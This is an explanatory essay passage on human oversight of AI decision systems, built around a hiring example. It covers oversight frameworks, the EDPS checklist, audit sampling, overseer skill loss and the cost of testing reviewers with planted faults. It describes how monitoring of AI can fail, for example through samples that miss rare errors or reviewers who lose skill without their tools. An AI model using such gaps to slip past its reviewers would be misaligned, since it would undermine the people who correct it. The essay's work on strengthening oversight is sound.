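Gaube and colleagues published a framework in March 2026 that gives longer-term oversight a larger place. It grew out of a 2025 seminar that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, describe. The framework separates the task, such as choosing whom to interview, from the oversight of that task. Oversight then has three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm.
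- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

In each layer, people monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Setting a target can be part of the task or part of oversight, depending on why someone does it. The last column of the table applies the framework's definitions to the recruiter's settings.

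| Layer | Intervention in the hiring example | Target-setting that would fit there |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | None, as this is the work under oversight | Entering 70 to get a manageable shortlist |
| Real-time oversight | Ignoring a faulty score and assessing the applicant independently | Little, because a new cut-off affects everyone |
| Systemic oversight | Warning the other overseers or stopping the scoring software | Lowering the interview's weight after finding that poor audio reduces scores |
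| Compliance oversight | Stopping the software and suggesting how to make it fair | Forbidding any weight on interviews until the transcripts improve |

A recruiter who enters a target of 70 and a technician who changes a weight may use the same screen, but only the technician is acting to reduce a risk. For oversight to work, information also has to pass between the layers of oversight. A manager who finds a garbled transcript can help that applicant, and reporting it may lead the technician to find many more. An employer could test this by deliberately introducing a fault and checking whether reports of it reach someone who can change the settings.

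Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting oversight arrangements, which they filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template is useful for planning, but they did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

### The EU supervisor's checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is more specific. EU institutions can use it to assess their own oversight, though the EDPS says that it is not a formal test of compliance. Among other things, an institution should check whether it:

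- lets operators pause the whole system without fear of reprisal;
- limits each operator's workload per shift and keeps them off other tasks while they oversee;
- periodically tests how operators decide without the system;
- plants anomalies and records how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided this harms nobody;
- records and analyses every override;
- has more than one person independently oversee decisions with a serious effect on someone;
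- reviews the oversight procedure whenever the system changes.

The EDPS suggests error detection rates and override frequency as performance indicators. Anna and Tom would have the same override frequency, so an institution that tracked only this indicator would learn little. The checklist also sets no pass marks, so an employer could tick the box for planting anomalies even if its managers missed nearly all of them.

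Institutions should also audit a sample of decision logs; the EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example. A sample that size is enough to estimate how often a common error occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one. If four of 1,000 applicants had garbled transcripts, a random 10 per cent sample would miss all four about two times in three. An employer that already suspects audio problems should check every file with poor sound quality.

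The EDPS warns that oversight cannot make up for a bad system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, it has design faults, and an organisation should deal with the risks before using it. The EDPS does not define "frequent", so it is unclear whether 50 errors in 1,000 decisions would be too many. But the warning is sensible, because a system that needs constant correction is safe only if its overseer resembles Anna. The warning should not count against a system that works well and deliberately passes uncertain cases to a person.

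### Evidence before deployment

An employer finds out that its reviewer is more like Tom only after the tool has rejected people. Green proposes an approach called institutional oversight, in which government agencies would produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Green thinks some uses, such as predictive policing, should be banned outright. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green accepts mostly automated decisions and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In between, people should use the algorithm only if research shows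 that it helps them decide.

An agency that relies on people to oversee an algorithm must also show that they can do it. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on lay people and then testing practitioners. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if the results were good, and would keep monitoring because the way people use algorithms changes over time.

The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

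Green's proposal would give affected people a chance to object to a target before anyone applied it to them. It also covers the choice of what to predict, because the agency would have to show that it can measure the outcome validly. A hospital that ranked patients by predicted spending would have had to defend using cost as a measure of need.

The proposal would be harder to apply to a private employer, which has no council to approve its plans. Practitioners may also be more careful in an experiment than in their everyday work. Green acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to get robust public participation in decisions about algorithms. Even so, placing the burden of proof on the agency seems right, because it can run experiments that a rejected applicant cannot.

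### The overseer's job

Good overseers can perform poorly if their job is badly designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak, concentrate on borderline grades, or pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

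Learning the AI's weaknesses is probably a good strategy, but choosing enjoyable tests works only if those tests happen to contain the errors. The workshop participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work and contact with other overseers. The researchers derived 12 design considerations from these wishes and an established model of good work, which covers stimulation, mastery, agency, relationships and tolerable demands. The workshops did not test whether meeting the participants' wishes helps overseers catch more errors.

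Overseers also need practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI was introduced, the share of colonoscopies done without it in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a loss of skill is only one possible explanation.

In their simulation, an organisation could get into this position without being careless. Reviewers work with an automated checker that sometimes goes down. Replacing the least informative checker with the most informative one raises the share of errors that the reviewers and checker catch together from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent. But the organisation then stops paying for practice, and when the checker is down, the reviewers catch only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75.0 per cent under the weaker checker. Testing people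 only with their usual tools would therefore make the better-equipped organisation look safer.

Nuclear regulators in the United States require reactor operators to practice regularly, working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. The employer could similarly have managers assess some applications without the tool, which would both maintain and measure their skill.

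### What an employer can afford

It is easy to check whether a stop button exists, but finding out whether anyone would press it in time takes an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe this as a choice between checklists, which may certify ineffective oversight, and empirical tests, which require expertise and whose results may not apply to another workplace. They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear answer.

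At five minutes a file, a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean applications would take each manager nearly 17 hours. That is a fifth of the time needed to read all 1,000 real applications, and the employer might have to repeat the test after each software update. A software company could divide this work among managers from many customers, but the results might not hold for an employer that gives its managers less time.

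Choosing a better system can also reduce the work of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. For 1,000 applications, the difference would be 96 files, or eight hours of a manager's time.

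Few of these measures have been tested in real use. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, notes that independent evaluations of oversight mostly take place under simulated conditions. The bail and child welfare studies are exceptions because they used real decisions. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands used its actual product, but the participants were paid testers. Gan and Gan present their measurements as proposals.

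A small employer could still start by adding 20 made-up applications, ten of them faulty, to each manager's normal queue. Each manager would spend less than two hours on them. Anna would probably catch about eight of the ten faults and Tom about one. Ten applications without faults are too few to measure false alarms well, and the test would not reveal a gradual loss of skill.
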